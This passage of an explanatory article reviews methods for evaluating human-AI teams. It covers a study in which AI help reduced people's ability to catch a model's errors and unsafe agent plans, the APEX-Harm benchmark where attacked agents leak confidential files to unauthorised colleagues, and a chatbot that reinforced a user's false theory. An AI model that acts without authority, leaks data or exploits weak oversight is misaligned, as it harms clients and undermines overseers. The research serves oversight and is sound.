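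The Stanford team was still preparing its own evaluations when it published the page, but others have begun. *GIM* (2026), a general benchmark, scores 195 people working with AI on the same scale as models working alone. *CentaurEval* tests programming with 45 templates for problems that neither a person nor a model can solve alone. These problems make it easy to see whether a team works well, but not how often ordinary programming needs a team. As models improve, they may also become able to solve the problems alone. *cyborg evals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests using tasks of widely varying difficulty that resemble paid work, so that a test stays useful for longer.

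*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* offers some support for testing people and AI as a team. In the study, 667 people solved reasoning problems with and without AI. GPT-4o helped them more than Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, but the gap between the models was smaller when people used them. Standalone scores would therefore have exaggerated how much the choice of model mattered to users. People with lower ability gained the most. Both models are now old, so the size of these effects may have changed.

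### Cost, speed and artificial participants

One objection to these proposals is that testing people is slow and expensive. Researchers have to get ethical approval, recruit participants and supervise them, while a benchmark can run overnight. Kulveit and colleagues reply that testers could share platforms and recruit through specialist companies like those that find volunteers for clinical trials. Another LessWrong post, *we need to get serious about uplift studies*, adds that researchers could save money by running several kinds of study together, since each needs new tasks and engineers to attempt them.

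Kulveit and colleagues answer the objection about speed by reserving tests with real participants for systems close to release. That is sensible, but companies also change their products after release. For example, a trial of ChatGPT run before it could draw on earlier chats would have missed any effect of that feature on Brooks.

Another objection is that people vary too much for the results to be repeatable. Kulveit and colleagues point to standard remedies, such as larger samples and testing the same person under several conditions. They are most concerned that people differ in their skill at using AI, and want researchers to learn to measure that skill first. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, for example, some novices hardly used the models, so a different group might have got more help from them.

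Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that the field of human-computer interaction has good ways to measure trust and mental effort, but these rely on questionnaires or trained observers, which would be impractical for a public ranking with hundreds of entries. They hope to estimate trust and mental effort from records of the conversation instead. Researchers would first have to check those estimates against people's experience, especially if developers planned to train models to score better on them.

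Simulated users would solve many of these problems if they behaved like people. Kulveit and colleagues admit that current ones probably underrepresent tiredness, emotion, bias and the variety of real users, so they would use them only for early screening. Musslick (2025) tested a model that researchers had trained to imitate human choices in psychology experiments, and found that its behaviour diverged from people's. (The model is called Centaur but has nothing to do with centaur evaluations.)

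Even for screening, tests with simulated users must be roughly right about which version of a model is better. But in the medical chatbot trial by Bean and colleagues, simulated patients were poor predictors of how real people would do.

Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* explains what researchers must assume to predict real results from simulated ones. The simulation must capture everything about a change that affects how people respond, and the relationship between simulated and human results must be the same in the new test as in earlier ones. Researchers rarely check these assumptions. A new model may well break them, because it can behave in ways nobody saw when comparing the simulation with people. Developers would then need regular trials with real people to know whether the simulated ones were still useful.

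### Do people and models make different mistakes?

Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, argues that a model can make work safer even if it makes many mistakes, provided they differ from the mistakes a person makes. He is responding to a laboratory safety benchmark whose creators considered models unsafe partly because none identified more than 70 per cent of hazards. Radpour objects that this shortfall would matter most if the model worked alone. A model that checks a tired researcher's plan only has to notice some of the hazards the researcher missed.

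The size of the benefit depends on how far their errors overlap. If the person and the model each miss a share p of hazards, and the correlation between their errors is r, then:

**Share that both miss = p² + r × p × (1 − p)**

When two checks each miss 10 per cent of hazards, the share that both miss depends on r, the correlation between their errors. If the errors are independent, r is 0 and the share is 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent. If r is 0.5, the share is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 5.5 per cent. If r is 1, the checks always miss the same hazards, so the share is 10 per cent and the second check catches nothing the first missed.

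Radpour's examples assume independent errors. In one, a person detects 80 per cent of hazards and a model detects 70 per cent, so the two together miss 0.2 × 0.3 = 6 per cent. He recognises that errors can become correlated when people trust a model too much, and calls this the most dangerous situation. He expects errors to remain largely uncorrelated when the model only advises or audits, but presents no experiment to show this.

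The calculation also assumes that the person acts on every correct warning. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 steps in an experiment are hazardous, and the model flags seven of them along with 5 per cent of the safe steps. The researcher would see about 57 warnings, about 50 of them false. Radpour considers false alarms an inconvenience compared with a missed hazard. That is true of any single alarm, but after a few weeks of such warnings many people would stop reading them.

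An earlier meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments on human-AI teams. On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, so U was typically above 1 and S below 1. The losses were mainly in decision-making tasks, and teams did relatively better at creating content. Teams also tended to do well when the person alone was better than the AI alone. Radpour cites this work in support of teams that outperform people alone, but it gives much less reason to hope that they will also outperform the AI.

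These experiments date from before mid-2023, so most of them tested much simpler systems than today's, but the pattern hasn't disappeared. *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) compared teams that checked whether social science results were reproducible, and found what its title states.

### A large test of complementary errors

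*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026) tests Radpour's idea much more directly. It reports 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions related to overseeing AI. Some questions asked whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or whether a model was being deceptive, while others tested facts, reasoning or bias. At least three people answered each question in each condition, and the most common answer counted as the group's.

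Without help, the groups answered 62.5 per cent of questions correctly, and Claude Sonnet answered 65.3 per cent correctly. On 12.7 per cent of questions, the group was right and Sonnet was wrong. Anyone who always knew which of the two to believe would therefore have been right on 65.3 + 12.7 = 78.0 per cent of questions.

People's errors correlated with the models' errors at 0.41, while the errors of Sonnet and Google's Gemini correlated with each other at 0.60. This supports using a person rather than a second model as a check. At these correlations, if each checker missed 10 per cent of hazards, 4.7 per cent would get past both a person and a model, compared with 6.4 per cent for two models.

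But 0.41 is far from independence. If it applied to Radpour's example, the person and the model would both miss about 13.5 per cent of hazards instead of 6 per cent. The person alone misses 20 per cent, so the model would still help, but by less than half as much as he calculated.

Shi and colleagues then gave people two kinds of help. In one, Sonnet suggested up to three answers in random order, with short reasons but without showing its confidence. In the other, Gemini split the question into parts, answered those where its confidence was high and left the rest to the person.

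| Group accuracy | Without help | Sonnet's suggestions | Gemini's smaller parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Questions Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | – |
| Questions Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | – | 21.8% |

Gemini's help raised overall accuracy by two points, but people corrected its errors much less often. Out of every 1,000 questions, Gemini alone gets about 366 wrong. Groups without help answer about 132 of those correctly, while groups with its help answer only about 80, a loss of about 52. On the questions Gemini gets right, groups with its help gain about 73 correct answers. This gain outweighs the loss if the only aim is to improve people's scores, but it matters little for catching Gemini's mistakes, where the loss is serious.

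AI help also made groups worse at recognising unsafe plans, but better at recognising safe ones, in a task that closely resembles real oversight. When an AI agent's detailed plan was unsafe, groups without help recognised this 89.7 per cent of the time, compared with 81.2 per cent with Sonnet's help and 84.9 per cent with Gemini's.

Offering alternatives did little to prevent this. On a set of questions about lying, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another of its suggestions was right, people who chose one of the suggestions picked the right one only 11 per cent of the time. They couldn't see which answer Sonnet ranked highest, so perhaps its reasons for the wrong answer were more convincing. Gemini's method was supposed to leave the hard parts to people, but on questions about culture it filled in 96 per cent of the parts itself.

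Shi and colleagues also looked for an automatic way to choose between the person's answer and the model's, using signals such as how confident each was. Across 260 combinations of dataset, signal and method, even the best rule for each combination averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two alone. Most of the possible gain has therefore not been achieved, because nobody can yet reliably tell which of the two is right.

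The study has several limitations. Shi and colleagues treat the comparisons between kinds of help as observational, so differences in the results may not be due entirely to the help. They deliberately chose questions that models often got wrong, which makes people look more useful than they would on easier work. For two datasets, which contain almost 40 per cent of the questions, the models could search the web when answering alone but not when helping people, so the advice people saw may have been worse than the model answers they were compared with. The researchers acknowledge that the study had no ethics review or explicit consent procedure, and a regular testing programme would need both.

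Even so, the results suggest a simple change to how people check a model's work. A programmer could list the flaws she finds in some code before seeing the model's list, so that the model can't influence her first judgement. Another option is to show people evidence without the model's conclusion. In an earlier fact-checking study, this helped people rely on a model more appropriately. Shi and colleagues recommend testing both methods on questions where the model is confident and wrong.

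### When does harm become unavoidable?

All these tests measure how people and models perform on a set of tasks. In *Human-AI Safety*, Bajcsy and Fisac (2024) instead ask when in an interaction it becomes too late to prevent harm. Their approach comes from control theory, the mathematics engineers use to keep aircraft and robots safe. They treat the person and the model as a single system that changes whenever either one acts.

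Suppose a self-driving car is travelling at 30 metres per second towards stationary traffic 100 metres ahead. Its brakes can slow it by 6 metres per second every second, so it needs 30² ÷ (2 × 6) = 75 metres to stop. If it brakes now, it will stop with 25 metres to spare. If it waits one more second, it will be 70 metres away and will crash unless it can steer around the traffic. The car has not crashed at either moment, so a test that checks only for collisions would rate both as safe.

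Bajcsy and Fisac score each situation by the smallest safety margin that would occur if the AI followed its best strategy and the person behaved in the worst way the analysis allows. The car's score is 25 metres at first and −5 metres one second later. A negative score means that the AI can no longer guarantee that it will prevent harm.

They apply the same reasoning to a child who asks a chatbot for help with food and might put a metal bowl in the microwave.

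| Situation | Can the chatbot still prevent harm? |
|---|---|
| The child asks how to make popcorn | Yes, by specifying a microwave-safe bowl |
| The chatbot has said to use "a bowl", and the child has picked a metal one and asks how long to heat it | Yes, by asking what the bowl is made of |
| The chatbot has said "four minutes", and the child has gone to press the button | No |

The middle row shows why modeling the person is so hard. It depends on the child coming back with another question. If the child might start the microwave without asking, it was already too late once the chatbot had said "a bowl".

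Bajcsy and Fisac propose a "safety filter" that would check each reply before the chatbot sends it. The filter would predict whether the chatbot could still prevent harm after that reply by switching to a very cautious strategy. If it could not, the filter would replace the reply with a safer one. They prove that such a system never enters a situation it recognises as harmful, as long as it starts in a safe one, its predictions are accurate and the person behaves within the limits the designers assumed.

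Those limits are difficult to set. If designers assume that a person might do anything, they must allow for the child ignoring the warning and using the metal bowl anyway, so the chatbot would have to refuse to discuss popcorn. Bajcsy and Fisac suggest that designers could assume people will not knowingly do something harmful. This works for popcorn, but it would leave out attackers and many people who are thinking of harming themselves, who are among the users developers worry about most.

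The proof also covers only the harm the AI recognises. A chatbot that had accepted Brooks's theory might not have treated his growing certainty as harmful, so his situation could have got worse without breaking the guarantee. Brooks's case also had no obvious point of no return, since he eventually recovered after consulting another chatbot. Bajcsy and Fisac expect only statistical assurances for chatbots in the near future. They also warn that someone could use the same methods to steer people towards harm.

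The evidence consists of a few sample chats in which GPT-4 recognised hazards such as a metal bowl in a microwave. But evaluators could use a simpler version of the idea without building the filter. They could start a model at different points in a conversation that is going wrong, let it continue with a volunteer or a simulated user, and record how late it can start and still correct the problem. Tests with volunteers could safely use harmless mistakes, such as a false belief about a made-up product.

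### Agents in shared workspaces

Many people now have AI agents work with files and messages that their colleagues can also change. In *APEX-Harm*, Yang, Bibi and colleagues (2026) tested how 12 models behave when someone with access to such a workspace tries to misuse the agent. They adapted 15 jobs in banking, consulting and law into 180 test cases, each with more than 100 files as well as email, a calendar and chat. They scored how well the agent did the job and separately recorded whether it took any unauthorized action, such as revealing confidential information.

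The quality of an agent's work was poor evidence of whether it behaved safely. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest average score for work quality, 0.877 out of 1, but attacks on it succeeded in 33 per cent of cases. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.790, and attacks on it succeeded in 8 per cent. A client who saw only the finished report might have no reason to suspect that the agent had shared their secrets.

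The success of attacks also depended on what the user had asked the agent to do. Attacks succeeded most often when the user had asked it to run a program without knowing that the attacker controlled it, with average rates from 73 to 84 per cent, compared with below 30 per cent in the other cases. The agents were better at protecting information from outsiders than from colleagues. They often refused to send it by email or through an external link but put it in a shared folder or calendar that an unauthorised colleague could read.

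Running all 180 cases with Gemini 3.8 Flash cost about $103 and took less than 90 minutes, so a developer could repeat the test for every new version. The test is cheap because no real users or colleagues take part, but their actions could change the outcome. An alert employee might prevent harm by noticing a strange calendar entry, or a busy one might approve a request that the agent had rightly questioned. Yang and colleagues also ran each case only once per model, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

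### Failures that develop over months

Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026), in *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, reviewed research from fields including healthcare, journalism and defence, and arranged the failures by when they tend to appear:

| Stage | Typical failures |
|---|---|
| Dividing the work | People misjudge what they are good at, or nobody is sure who makes the decision |
| Working together | People have too much to check, or accept a fluent answer too soon |
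| Getting feedback | People don't learn when the model is unreliable, or ignore warnings because there are too many |
| Long-term use | People lose skills, become anxious or exhausted, or stop taking responsibility for decisions |

They think one failure often leads to another. For example, an employee with too many outputs to check may begin to trust them without reading them. She then gets less practice, loses confidence in her own judgement and relies on the model even more. Attempts to fix one problem can also make another worse. Detailed explanations are supposed to help doctors spot a model's errors, but a doctor with no time to read them may accept the answer anyway.

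This is a useful list of things to look for, but it doesn't measure anything. Ahmed and colleagues say that the strength and direction of the links are still "largely untested". With six groups of risks that can all affect one another, the theory could explain almost any bad result after the fact. Researchers could test one link at a time. For example, they might give longer explanations to a randomly chosen half of a company's reviewers, then compare how tired the two groups are, how many errors they catch, and how well they work without the model six months later, though few AI evaluations last that long.

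### Choosing between the proposals

| Proposal | What it would measure | Main cost | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three tiers | Results, effects on the person and quality of the collaboration | Trials with real participants | An argument, with no trial |
| Centaur evaluations | Performance for a given amount of computing and human time | Recruiting and paying participants | A few early benchmarks |
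| Joint reliability | How often the person and the model miss the same hazard | Having both judge the same cases | Calculations that assume independent errors |
| Complementarity tests | Whether people still correct the model's errors when it helps them | $15 per hour-long session, plus staff | One large study, with mostly unrealised gains |
| Control theory | Whether it is still possible to prevent harm | Building a realistic model of the user | A mathematical proof and a few sample chats |
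| APEX-Harm | How well an agent works, and whether it acts without authority | About $103 for one model | Tests of 12 models without real users |
| Lifecycle taxonomy | Nothing directly, but it suggests what to look for | Months of follow-up to test its claims | A review of earlier research |

A company that makes a coding agent could combine several of these at reasonable cost. It could run a workspace test on every version and, before each major release, ask a few dozen programmers to look for planted flaws with and without the agent's help. The most important result would be how many of the agent's own errors the programmers caught, because their overall score could rise while that number fell. The company could also retest the same programmers without the agent once a year to see whether they were losing the skills they need to check its work.

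When the user is planning an attack, a more effective human-AI team is a worse result. An evaluator could still use the centaur formula with proxy tasks to see how much an attacker's time and skill matter.
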